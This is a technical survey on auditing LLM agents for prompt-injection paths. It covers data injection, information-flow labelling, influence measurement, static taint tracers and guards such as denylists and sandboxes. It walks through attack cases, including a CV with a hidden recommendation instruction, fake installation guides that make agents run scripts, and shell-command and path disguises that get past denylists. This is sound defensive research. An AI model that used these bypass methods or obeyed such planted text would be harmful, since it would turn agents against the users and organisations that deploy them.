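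PRISM handles yes-or-no answers correctly in principle. Their label, *Binary Decision*, lies outside N, so the rule marks them as tainted. But in the security test, only 4 of the 20 pairs with that label were real cases, and an auditor who prioritized by those rates would check yes-or-no answers late. The rate reflects the operations tested, which were classic ones such as running code or querying a database. A bare "yes" is useless as a shell command. A shop's own code, however, may pay a stranger based only on a "yes".

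The amount of untrusted information that survives the model is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can do with it. Choosing one of the support agent's three tools takes only log₂ 3 bits, about 1.6, but an attacker who can influence that choice has more power than one who can put a whole paragraph in the category field.

### False data without an instruction

The hostile input discussed so far could have been an instruction, which a filter might recognise. Kim and colleagues describe *data injection*, in which the attacker supplies false information and the agent acts on it while trying to help the user.

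In their first example, a user asks an agent to look up the news and email a summary. The attacker has published a page with false claims and a link to a fake login page. The agent finds the page, summarises it and sends the email, as the user asked. The attacker has chosen part of the email's text without giving the agent any instructions. *SPA* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent makes a bank transfer, calling the right tools in the right order, but with the attacker's account number as the destination.

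False data can also determine the agent's next action. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a guide in a fake repository that includes a command to download and run a script. This looks normal because any installation guide contains commands. The agent treats the guide as instructions because the user asked it to, so it runs the script with its shell tool and installs the attacker's software.

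Kim and colleagues partly blame the request for being ambiguous and unsafe, but consider it unreasonable to expect users to foresee such consequences. That seems right for an audit too, because a user who asks for an installation has not agreed to run whatever the first search result contains. The auditor has to record the path from the web page to the shell even if nothing on the page looks like an attack.

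*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) benchmarks this kind of attack by fitting the planted content to a decision the agent already faces. In one group of cases, the agent settles disputes between buyers and sellers on an online marketplace, and either party may be the attacker. The rules rank the platform's own data and the listing at the time of sale above the parties' claims, and the agent fails when it lets a claim override those records. The agent has to read both parties' statements to do its job, so untrusted text can't be kept out of the prompt.

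The support agent has the same difficulty. A customer's email claiming that a parcel never arrived is ordinary and should influence the reply. But if the model also approves a refund based on the email without checking the delivery record, a false claim can trigger a refund just as an injected command could. PRISM would report the email as reachable in both cases. The auditor can't determine from that result which facts the shop meant to accept from the customer.

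### Leaving out the documents that don't matter

PRISM labels a callsite before the program runs. Other methods work during a run, when the system has a record of which documents the model has received. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) observe in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that models often receive more input than they need. Ordinary information-flow tracking gives an answer the label of the least trusted document in the prompt. As an agent collects documents, almost everything it writes ends up labeled untrusted, a problem known as label creep.

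In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A search returns a trusted source that gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million. The conservative rule labels that answer untrusted, although the trusted source alone was enough to produce it.

Their method first runs the model on all the documents, C, and records the answer, y. It then computes how probable the same answer would have been if the model had seen only the documents that meet a stricter standard of trust, C′. The condition for accepting the smaller set is

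U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ

where U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, and λ is the loss that the developer will tolerate. If the smaller set passes, the system runs the model again on C′ alone and returns the new answer with the better label.

The second run makes this method safer than an estimate of influence alone. Even if an attacker fools the calculation, or the calculation wrongly excludes an important document, the model produces the returned answer without seeing the excluded documents. Their authors therefore can't have influenced its content, and the worst outcome is a poor answer. PRISM offers no such protection when it drops a placeholder by mistake, because the placeholder was already in the prompt.

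Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, released in 2023. Of 40 invented agent conversations, 20 allowed a better label because the untrusted document was redundant or irrelevant. The method found the better label in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the models directly which documents had influenced the answer found it in 9 and 16. The method did less well on a larger set of questions about news articles. Even when the search had supplied all the necessary articles, it improved 57% of the labels that could be improved with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.

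These figures are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. It depends on documents having correct labels when they enter the system, which Siddiqui and colleagues assume they do. They also mention, as an advantage, that a trusted source can endorse an untrusted one by repeating it. This could backfire in a shop if an employee pastes a customer's email into an internal note, because the customer's text then acquires the employee's label.

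The system needs a modest number of model calls when there are only two labels, trusted and untrusted, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of documents when there are many unrelated labels. An attacker can also add distracting text that makes the answer depend on untrusted documents, which prevents the system from giving the answer a more trusted label and limits what it may do with the answer.

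The method works for the report example, where the model can write the same code without reading the customer's email. It can't remove the untrusted label from a reply to that email, however well the calculation works, because the model has to read the complaint to answer it.

### Measuring influence in bits

When the untrusted text has to stay, an analyst may still want to know which part of the output it affected. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this for individual spans of text. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, needs access to the model's internals, which represent each piece of text as a list of numbers. It calculates how much small changes to a span's numbers would shift the model's next-word probabilities. If the probabilities hardly shift, little information flows from the span to the output.

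The score for a span is

GIF = ½ log det(I + τG) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ sets the size of the small changes and I is the identity matrix. The matrix G records how strongly changes in each direction affect the output, and the values λᵢ are its strengths along independent directions (they have nothing to do with the tolerance λ above). Adding up the logarithms gives a quantity of information. Štorek and colleagues proved with the proof checker Lean that, as τ approaches zero, the true flow from such changes does not exceed the score, apart from an error that shrinks faster than τ.

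The main example is an agent that screens job applicants. The employer's prompt requires five years of experience with Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript hides in his CV an instruction to recommend him at a salary of 200,000 dollars, and the model follows it. The hidden instruction accounts for 82 bits of flow into the recommendation, the employer's criteria for 27 and the remaining text for 16. An auditor can see from the ranking that the applicant had more influence on the result than the employer did.

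The method also finds influence that a test of attack success can miss. In one run, planted text told an agent to forward a particular email to an attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent details of a calendar event instead, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient field to the planted text. This run counts as a finding in a reachability audit because an outsider chose where the agent sent its mail.

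Štorek and colleagues tested six open models on two prompt-injection benchmarks and one privacy-leak benchmark. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a harmful run above a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Using the 50 most influential pieces of text, GIF averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on the injection benchmarks and 0.75 on privacy. A method based on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier text, averaged 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57 on the same three benchmarks. The calculation required knowing in advance which text was malicious or private, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

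A more practical test gave the top one to three spans to a language model, which then decided whether to allow the action. Its detection scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those of the same model reading the entire run. On the injection benchmarks, showing it only the top span reduced the text it read by 63 to 73%. GIF also worked when a small model replaced the one that had produced the run. The F1 score changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, even when the original model was up to 200 times larger, so developers may be able to use GIF with commercial models whose internals they can't see.

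The proof covers only small changes around one prompt, while an attacker can replace the whole email. The formula suggests that this matters when the model is nearly certain. For a choice between yes and no, G contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". If the model is 99.9% sure that it should approve a refund because the email reports a lost parcel, that factor is about 250 times smaller than for an even choice. A small change then hardly affects the answer, but removing the claim might lead to a refusal. Štorek and colleagues avoid part of this problem by ranking spans against each other instead of using a fixed threshold in bits, since the factor is the same for every span, but a low score still doesn't prove that a span is safe.

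A high score does not prove an attack either. For example, the order number in a customer's email should determine which record `lookup_order` fetches. Štorek and colleagues accept that untrusted text may be harmless and necessary for the task, and leave that judgement to the second model. *AttriGuard* (2026) tries to build the judgement into the definition, which covers only influence on a tool call beyond what the user's task warrants. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure that difference. When a legitimate tool supplied a value that an authorised action needed, the signal under study moved in the same direction as in an attack.

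For the refund, the customer's email has to supply the order number, and the shop's order record should supply the amount. That rule comes from the shop's policy, and someone has to write it down before measuring influence can show that a payment broke it.

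## Tracing model output through program code

A customer's email may influence the model's answer, but the answer has no effect until the program passes it to a function that acts on it. Static tracing searches the source code for paths from the model's output to such functions, without running the program. It requires no test server or working attack, so one team can scan thousands of projects. But the analyst sees only what the code permits and has to guess at anything determined only at run time.

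### Five steps on a ten-line program

The program below is a simplified version of the support agent's report feature. It prompts a model to write Python code that counts refunds for the product mentioned in a customer's email, then runs that code. `SETUP_CODE` is a fixed string that the developer wrote.

```python
 1  def ask_model(text):
 2      answer = client.responses.create(model=MODEL, input=text)
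 3      return answer.output_text
 4  def run_report(python_code):
 5      exec(SETUP_CODE)
 6      exec(python_code)
 7  def handle_email(email):
 8      prompt = "Write Python that counts refunds for the product in: " + email
 9      code = ask_model(prompt)
10      run_report(code)
```

Tracing begins with the sources, which here are the calls that return model text. Line 2 calls OpenAI's interface, so a tracer that lists that call as a source marks `answer`. Developers often write such a call once, inside a wrapper like `ask_model`, and use the wrapper everywhere else. If the tracer recognises line 2, it can follow the text out of the wrapper. If it doesn't, for example because another file creates `client` and the tracer can't determine its type, someone has to list `ask_model` itself as a source, or everything after it stays unmarked.

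The next step is to find the sinks, which here are the calls to `exec` on lines 5 and 6 that run a string as Python code. This takes little more than a text search, but a match proves little on its own. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) treats a matched operation as only a candidate, because the model may not control it and untrusted text may never reach it.

The tracer then builds two maps of the program. The call graph records which functions call which. Here, `handle_email` calls `ask_model` and `run_report`, and `run_report` calls `exec` twice. The data-flow graph connects each place that sets a value to the places that use it. In this program, it links `answer` on line 2 to the text that line 3 returns, then to `code` on line 9, the parameter `python_code` on line 4 and the `exec` on line 6. Nothing connects the model to line 5, because `SETUP_CODE` never changes.

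In a large program, a tracer can search for paths from both ends. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, go forward from the model calls to collect F, the functions that marked text enters, and backward from the sinks to collect B, the functions that supply a sink's argument. The candidates are the functions in both sets:

I = F ∩ B

In the ten-line example, the candidate functions are `handle_email` and `run_report`. Being a candidate doesn't establish that a function passes model text to a sink, because it can receive model text and pass unrelated data to the sink, as `run_report` does on line 5. The tracer therefore checks each candidate for an unbroken flow of data from the model's output to the sink. The flow to line 6 passes this check.

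The last step is pruning, which removes paths that no outsider could use. The analyst could drop the path from `email` to `exec` if line 8 contained a fixed question instead of the email and the model read nothing else from outside. A check between lines 9 and 10 that rejected every dangerous program would also justify dropping it. The code has neither, so the path stays in the report.

### Following calls without following data

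LLMSmith, an early tool for this kind of search, follows function calls but not the data passed in them. Liu, Deng and colleagues used it in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) to look for remote code execution flaws, which let an outsider run code on someone else's machine. LLMSmith searches for chains of calls from a function users can reach to a sink, then tries prepared prompts against them. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) lists early results of 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks and 17 vulnerable applications among 51.

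LLMSmith did much worse in a later test. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service. Of the 342 chains it reported, 10 were real vulnerabilities (2.92% precision), so an auditor would read about 34 reports for each real flaw. It also missed 25 of the 35 known flaws in those agents. The testers had built a competing tool, AgentFuzz, which tests agents by running them. Their list of known flaws came from the two tools' findings, so LLMSmith may have missed more.

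Many of the 332 false alarms arose because users couldn't control what reached the sink. On the ten-line program, a tool that follows only calls would report two chains from `handle_email` to `exec`, including the harmless one on line 5. Most calls to sinks seem to be harmless. The 20 agents contain 828 calls to functions on AgentFuzz's longer list of sinks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged, and in 78 no prompt could control the input.

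Other false alarms came from calls that never happen. LLMSmith decides which functions call each other by matching their names as text. Python programs often don't declare an object's type, so a line such as `report.run()` could refer to the `run` method of any class. If another class has a `run` method that starts a shell command, LLMSmith can link `report.run()` to that command even though the program never runs it from there.

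LLMSmith also did not account for sanitisers, which are checks that restrict values before they reach a sink. BiSheng, one of the 20 agents, uses a strict text pattern that lets only certain numeric values through to `eval`, which runs a string as code. The chain of calls looks the same with or without this pattern.

Of the 25 missed flaws, 16 involved sinks that LLMSmith doesn't look for. Its list has only three functions, `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`, and adding more would be easy. The other nine involved indirect calls, in which the program decides at run time which function to call, and these misses are harder to fix.

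### Tools that the program picks by name

Suppose the developer wants the model to choose between several tools. `TOOLS` is a dictionary that maps each tool's name to its function, and the last two lines change:

```python
 9      call = json.loads(ask_model(prompt))
10      TOOLS[call["tool"]](call["input"])
```

No line now calls `run_report` directly. A person reading the code can see that the model may choose it, but a simple call graph has no link from `handle_email` to `run_report`, so the scan misses the path even though the program is as dangerous as before.

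Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a flaw of this form in a popular agent with three tools. The program read a tool's name from the model's answer, fetched that tool from a list and called its `run` method. One of the tools, which searched documents with a permission check, passed part of its input to `eval`. The agent's developers have since fixed the flaw.

An analyst can restore the missing links by describing how each framework handles tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight frameworks to find agents that can loop endlessly. Its scanner, IAL-Scan, records where a program creates an agent and gives it tools, then adds the calls that the framework will make later, such as those from a dispatcher to a tool. In 6,549 repositories, IAL-Scan reported 74 endless-loop failures, and manual review confirmed 68. Framework descriptions can therefore support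 a precise scan of many projects, but this result doesn't predict how well the same approach would find injection paths, which are a different flaw.

A reachability audit should link the dispatcher to every tool the agent can call. In an ordinary program, such a broad rule would add many calls that never happen. In an agent, the model supplies the name of the tool to call, and anyone who influences the model may influence that choice, so each link represents a call that could happen.

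### How TaintP2X finds sources and prunes paths

TaintP2X was presented by He and colleagues at the ICSE software engineering conference in April 2026. Unlike LLMSmith, it follows data as well as calls, and it starts from the model's output. It lists 236 functions as sinks and has 97 entries for sources, of which 49 cover interfaces from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and 48 cover libraries such as LangChain that pass requests on to them. Pysa, an existing open-source analyser for Python, does the tracing.

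To find wrappers, TaintP2X locates every call to one of the 97 interfaces and extracts the function or class around it. It then uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify whether that code acts as a source. If so, TaintP2X adds a rule that marks the code as one. In the ten-line program, this step would add `ask_model` as a source.

DeepSeek-V3 also prunes the paths. It drops a path if the developer built the prompt entirely from fixed text, because a user can't influence that prompt. It then examines the functions on each remaining path to assess whether any check makes the value safe.

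TaintP2X marks every model output as tainted, a broad rule that Xu and colleagues reject, and relies on pruning to reduce the resulting false alarms. Unlike PRISM, it doesn't label each placeholder separately, so it can keep a path even when the model ignores the only untrusted input.

The rule about fixed prompts is riskier. Suppose the shop's program sends the unchanging prompt "Summarise this week's news about garden hoses" and turns on a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers. The rule would drop this path because the prompt is a constant in the source code, even though strangers wrote the web pages the model reads. An auditor who applies this rule has to check which tools the call turns on as well as the text of the prompt.

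He and colleagues tested TaintP2X on 35 known vulnerabilities and found 27. LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz 7, partly because neither could analyse many of the cases. TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith comes almost entirely from the range of flaws it covers:

| Kind of flaw | Known cases | TaintP2X | LLMSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| SQL injection | 7 | 4 | Could not analyse |
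| Reading or writing files | 4 | 4 | Could not analyse |
| Requests to internal addresses | 2 | 1 | Could not analyse |

LLMSmith did far better on these 35 cases than on the 20 agents. One likely reason is that 17 of the cases came from earlier work on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, so the test includes flaws that these tools had helped to find.

### A scan of 4,772 repositories

For a larger test, He and colleagues collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contain both a model client and a sink. They kept 4,772, each with at least 50 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They added TaintP2X's components one at a time to see what each contributed.

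| Stage | Reports | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing from the 97 listed sources | 218 | 79 | 36% |
| With wrappers added as sources | 263 | 95 | 36% |
| After the model checks each path | 132 | 85 | 64% |
| After it also checks who controls the prompt | 114 | 78 | 68% |

Even without pruning, about one report in three was real, compared with one in 34 for LLMSmith on the 20 agents. The programs and reviewers differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that tracing data helps a great deal. Detecting wrappers added 45 reports that a scan with a fixed list of sources would have missed, and 16 of them were real.

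Pruning removed 132 false reports and, going by the figures in the table, 17 real ones. The check on who controls the prompt was the less useful of the two, since it removed 11 false reports but also 7 real ones. A developer with limited time may accept losing some real reports to have fewer false ones to read, but an auditor who has to establish that no path exists should keep the pruned paths and read them too.

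The paper's figures are not fully consistent. He and colleagues count only 4 real reports lost in the complete version and none in the stage before it, but the drop from 95 to 78 implies 17. They also say the scan found 101 valid paths in 75 repositories, although there were only 95 real reports before pruning and 78 after it. Different units may partly explain this. The first two rows of their results, together with the projects that had no report, add up to 4,772, so the 95 and 78 seem to count repositories, and one repository can contain several paths. But then the final number of repositories should be 78, not 75.

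Of the 101 paths, 74 end in running code or commands, 15 in opening files, nine in network requests, two in email attachments and one in a database query. LLMSmith's three functions account for 66 of them, and the longer list of sinks adds the other 35. The longer list still contains only general-purpose functions, so the shop's auditor would have to add `issue_refund` by hand to trace refunds.

The strongest evidence comes from the projects' own maintainers. He and colleagues submitted 40 issues, of which maintainers confirmed seven and fixed five. Nobody outside the team has confirmed the other 33, though they may still be correct, since maintainers can ignore a report for many reasons. The team did not submit other findings because the flaws were already public, did little harm, or were in test or demonstration code. A path in demonstration code is real, but an attacker gains nothing from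 it unless someone deploys that code.

Some of the remaining false alarms came from functions that look like model calls but aren't, and others from checks that take effect only when the program runs. The tool also flagged uses of `subprocess.Popen`, which starts another program, even when the developer had turned the shell off. He and colleagues consider those calls safe. They are safe if the developer has fixed which program starts and the model supplies a harmless argument, but turning the shell off doesn't help when the model can name the program. A visible check can also make unsafe code look safe if the check doesn't work, as He and colleagues showed for the programs ComfyUI and gpt-engineer.

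### Support in mainstream scanners

Xu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that CodeQL and Semgrep, scanners developers already use, do not treat model output as a source. This matters because most developers will never install a research prototype.

CodeQL's built-in checks still don't appear to trace a model's answers through program code. The system-prompt check for JavaScript and TypeScript also covers tool descriptions, according to GitHub's *System prompt injection*, but its paths end where data enters the model, so it doesn't cover what the program does with the answer. GitHub added an experimental Python check for prompt injection in version 2.24.1, and the July 2026 release, 2.26.0, extended the list of prompt sinks to more OpenAI, Anthropic and Google interfaces. GitHub's announcement of that release doesn't list the answers those interfaces return as a source to trace from. The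 September release, 2.26.4, which GitHub (2026) presented as an improvement for its automation service GitHub Actions, shows no sign of changing this.

GitHub advises moving user data out of the system prompt and into a message with the user role, so that the model treats it as content rather than as a trusted instruction. This change removes the alert, but the model still reads the data. If the program passes the model's answer to `exec`, the data can still influence what runs, even though the alert is gone.

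CodeQL users can write their own queries as well as run its built-in checks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this when they built the static part of AgentFuzz with 521 lines of CodeQL. An auditor could add the shop's model calls as sources in the same way.

The statement by Xu and colleagues may be out of date for Semgrep. In *Getting Ready for Mythos with Semgrep*, Amador Artiles (2026) announced 27 rules for applications that use AI, covering prompt injection and tools that expose a shell, among other patterns. He also lists improper output handling, the use of model output without adequate checks, among the risks that Semgrep covers. He doesn't explain whether the rules follow data from a model's answer to a sink or only recognise risky-looking code.

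At least two other companies do treat model output as a source. Cupovic's *Snyk Code Improvements* announced that Snyk's scanner now reports when untrusted data from a language model reaches a sensitive function, in every programming language the scanner supports. The *October 2025 change log* (2025) from Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a Python rule for improper handling of model output. A more detailed version in AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) covers more than ten model providers and more than 35 patterns for sinks, including `exec`, database queries and HTML responses. The HTML sinks matter for the support agent's draft replies. AWS also added a JavaScript rule that covers 18 providers and 14 types of vulnerability.

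These coverage figures don't show how many of a scanner's alerts are correct. Running the scanner on both versions of the ten-line program gives an auditor more useful information. An alert on line 6 of the first version shows that the scanner follows model output to `exec`, and an alert on the second shows that it can also follow a tool call through the dictionary. Hou and colleagues report that CodeQL and Semgrep don't model tool dispatch, so a scanner could flag the first version and miss the second.

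### What a static tracer misses

Tracing values misses decisions such as the yes-or-no refund, which the shop's program might carry out like this:

```python
if ask_model(prompt) == "yes":
    issue_refund(order_id, 40)
```

The order number comes from the shop's records and the amount is fixed, so the data-flow graph doesn't connect the model's answer to either argument. A tracer that follows only values therefore finds nothing, even with `issue_refund` on its list of sinks. To find the link between the answer and the refund, the auditor needs control dependencies, which connect a condition to the statements that run only when it holds. Many tracers leave these out because so much of a program depends on some condition that following them all would produce too many reports. A workable compromise is to follow only conditions that test model output directly, and only to sinks that can do serious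 harm.

Other paths depend on code that the tracer can't identify. A program can use reflection to find a function, or import a module, by a name that it computes or receives while running. He et al. list both, along with code generated at runtime, as weaknesses of the static analysis that TaintP2X uses. In two of their 101 paths, the model's text reached `importlib.import_module`, which loads a module by name. The model could then influence which module the program loaded, and a tracer can't follow a path into a module it can't identify.

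Plugins cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the shop lets staff install new tools while the agent is running, a scan of the original repository covers none of them. With OpenAI's programmatic tool calling, even the program that makes the calls doesn't exist until the model has answered. An auditor can still determine which tools such a program may call, since the developer has to provide them, but not the order of the calls or how one result feeds the next.

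A remote tool's code is on someone else's machine, so the tracer can follow a value only as far as the network request. If `issue_refund` sends its arguments to a payment company, the repository doesn't show whether the company checks that the order belongs to the customer. When a model provider runs the tool on its own servers, the shop's code may not even contain the request. The auditor should record such a path as unresolved, because a scan that stops at the edge of the repository hasn't shown that the path is safe.

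Deployment settings are also outside the Python code, so a tracer reports the same path through the ten lines whatever the container, the database role and the network allow. An auditor can read some of these settings in configuration files alongside the code. Someone has to check the rest on the running system, where even the settings in the files may have changed since the developer wrote them.

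## Whether a check on the path closes it

The ten-line report program passes the model's answer directly to `exec`. Most deployed programs have a guard between the two, such as a list of forbidden commands, a type check or a button an employee has to press. An auditor who finds a guard still has to determine whether it closes the path. A guard closes the path if nothing an untrusted author can get the model to write will pass it and do harm. A guard that stops nine attacks in ten makes harm less likely but leaves the path open, because an attacker can usually try again.

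The table starts with the guards that guarantee least.

| Guard | What it guarantees | When the path counts as closed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a prompt | Nothing about any single call, though harmful calls may become rarer | Never on this ground alone |
| Denylist | The program rejects the listed forms | The list covers every form that has the same effect |
| Allowlist | The program rejects everything else | Every listed form is harmless with every argument it accepts |
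| Strict type or parameterised query | A value can't turn into a command | The untrusted author may choose any value of that type |
| Sandbox | Effects stay inside it | Nothing inside it, or within its network reach, is worth attacking |
| Human approval | A person can stop the call | The person sees the exact action, can judge it, and no setting skips the step |
| Enforcement by origin | Data from some origins can't choose certain actions or arguments | Every value has the right label, and the policy matches its author's authority |

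### Instructions and tool descriptions

A rule in the support agent's prompt, such as "never refund more than the order's value", reaches the model as text alongside the customer's email. The model usually follows the rule, but nothing forces it to. Pedro and colleagues found wordings that got around such rules on their job site.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found that written guidance to the model can still make a large difference for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol. Of 1,856 tools on 100 servers, only 7.0% had any security guidance in their descriptions. The proposed method, Spellsmith, uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which arguments could carry hostile values and what kind of flaw they could trigger. It adds this information to the tool's description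 as a warning, along with rules on which calls to reject. Before a call runs, it also prompts the model to reconsider the request, the tool and the arguments.

The test used 792 attack prompts based on reported flaws in real servers, with GPT-4o as the model. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool's description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
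|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong kind of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| A warning about the flaw Spellsmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both parts in place, an attack succeeded in only one of the 792 cases. A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the right flaw, so much of the benefit seems to come from warning the model about its arguments, whichever flaw the warning names. The measures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls the model would refuse. The attack prompts came from a fixed set of ten jailbreak strategies, and an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal may succeed more often.

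Developers have good practical reasons to add such text anyway. Repairs to the servers' code changed 203.6 lines and took 37 days on average, and 4 of 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable afterwards. They can reword a tool's description in minutes, even if another company wrote the server. But the vulnerable function remains, so the auditor should record the path as open and note that the text makes use of the path less likely.

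### Lists of forbidden commands

A denylist runs in ordinary code, so persuasive text from the model has no effect on it, but someone has to anticipate every dangerous form. AnyNode, a component of the visual workflow program ComfyUI, turns a user's prompt into Python code and runs it. Before the code runs, a sanitiser parses it and looks for forbidden names, including `eval`, `exec` and `os`. He and colleagues found that the list omitted a lower-level way to open files. In their test, the model wrote code that used this method to create a file on the host and contained no forbidden names.

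Flowise, a drag-and-drop builder for language model applications, had a similar flaw in its agent for CSV files. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), a prompt injection could make the model write a Python script that passed the blocklist and ran without a sandbox. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) adds that the attacker didn't need to log in. The script ran with the permissions of Flowise's service account. Version 3.1.3 fixed the flaw.

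The same component had other flaws of this kind. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) describes one from April in which the component ran code without proper sandboxing. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69256* (2026), a logged-in user rather than a model wrote the code. A denylist blocked dangerous constructs, but it did not block a data-loading function from a permitted library, because the function's name matched nothing on the list. That function could run code hidden in a stored object.

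In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how common such gaps are. They collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, three agents that run shell commands. One list blocked six common commands that print files of secret settings, but other standard commands, including those for copying and comparing files, could still print those files.

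Chen and Lin built ShellSieve to find such alternatives among the programs on a standard Linux installation. A language model reads each program's documentation and proposes arguments that might make it perform one of seven file operations, such as reading, deleting or copying. ShellSieve then tries the command in a sandbox. To test reading, for example, it puts a fresh token in a file and checks whether the token appears in the output. If the attempt fails, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct the command.

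Chen and Lin call a denylist incomplete for an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation but misses another. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were incomplete. A list that was incomplete for file reading needed 217 more commands on average to block it completely. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing, as were commands with several uses, which list authors may have left out so that developers could keep using them. The experiment took three hours and 25 dollars of model use, so an attacker could search for gaps with as little time and money.

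Their definition assumes that an author who blocks one way of deleting files meant to block them all. Some authors probably only wanted to prevent accidents by an agent. A short list of common commands is useful for that, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can choose the command. Experienced developers leave gaps too. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, which it sends to a model for review even if the user's allowlist permits them. Chen and Lin found that the list lacked a standard text-processing program that can start a shell, and reported this to Anthropic.

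### One string with two readings

Even a complete list fails if the guard and the program behind it interpret the same text differently. Before a shell runs a command, it removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any nested commands to insert their output. A guard that compares the original text with a list of patterns therefore checks something other than the command that will run.

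In *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, the security company Adversa AI tested 11 popular open-source agents for this weakness. Its researchers disguised forbidden commands with quotation marks, variables and nested commands, fed encoded text through a decoder into a shell, and used ordinary programs with destructive options.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | 16 of 16 test cases got past opencode and 22 of 23 past Goose; Hermes failed on every kind of disguise |
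| Patterns compared after splitting the command as a shell would | Cline (optional setting), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 got past Cline and 4 of 18 past Roo-Code |
| The user's approval only | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No check remains once automatic execution is on |
| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The host is safe by default but exposed if the user turns the container off |
| A five-step evaluation | Continue | 0 of 21 could run without approval |

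Adversa AI concludes that ten of the eleven agents are exploitable, but only five of those ten had a text check that failed. The two agents with containers withstood the attack in their default setup. The full attack also needed automatic execution and a model that would write the harmful command (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the live tests).

Continue did best because its guard interprets a command much as the shell will. It splits the command into the shell's own units, asks the user for approval if the command contains variables, and evaluates nested commands by the same rules. It also checks whether the command passes data to an interpreter such as Python, then compares the result with a list of forbidden commands. Some nested commands and unusual options still get through. The guard also prompts users about many harmless commands, which gives them a reason to turn on automatic execution. In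 that mode, Continue's command-line version treats "ask the user" as permission, and 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run.

File paths can have two readings as well. In gpt-engineer, a model edits files that should all be in one working directory. The program makes sure that each path begins with that directory's name and then passes it to the operating system. But a path can also contain steps up to a parent directory, which the operating system follows only when it opens the file. He and colleagues used this to write a file outside the working directory. A safe version determines where the path leads before checking it:

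```python
path = resolve(requested_path)
if not is_inside(path, WORKSPACE):
    raise PermissionError
write_file(path, text)
```

The last line has to use `path`, not `requested_path`, or the program would again check one value and act on another. The equivalent for shell commands is to start a fixed program with a list of arguments, without a shell, so that nothing rewrites the text after the check.

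### Allowlists and remembered approvals

An allowlist is safer when its author forgets a command, because the program rejects that command instead of running it. But an entry can permit more than its author intended. In the live tests of Cline and Roo-Code, Adversa AI used a setup in which the developer had allowlisted a file-search program that can also delete the files it finds.

The personal assistant OpenClaw lets a user approve a command permanently. OSV's *CVE-2026-22175* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how versions before 2026.2.23 handled these approvals for commands run through wrappers. Wrappers here are programs that bundle many small tools, including a shell, and start whichever one the command names. According to dbugs' *PT-2026-25121*, which reproduces the advisory, a stored approval for a wrapper also covered any later command that used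 the same wrapper. Permanently approving one harmless command run this way therefore approved everything the bundled shell could do. Since the fix, OpenClaw ties the approval to the program inside the wrapper and refuses the command if it can't safely identify that program.

GCVE's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), another copy of the advisory, files this allowlist bypass under the weakness class for incomplete denylists. The label fits because OpenClaw had to recognise wrappers to apply the allowlist correctly, and it didn't recognise all of them. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) describes a related flaw as a "policy-runtime mismatch" because the policy check and the running system interpreted a wrapper command differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026) reported another bypass through wrappers in June, three months after the first record.

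Allowlists work best for values with no hidden structure. If the support agent's program accepts only "complaint", "question" or "return" as a category, no email can put a script in that field. The email can still influence which category the model chooses.

### Types and parameterised queries

The support agent's `order_id` must be an integer, so it can't contain a command for any interpreter. A parameterised query gives similar protection when the value has to be text. Both protections concern the value's form, so they would not have stopped strangers' order numbers, which were valid values in the chatbot that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe.

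The shop therefore has to check ownership as well:

```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
    (order_id, verified_customer_id),
)
```

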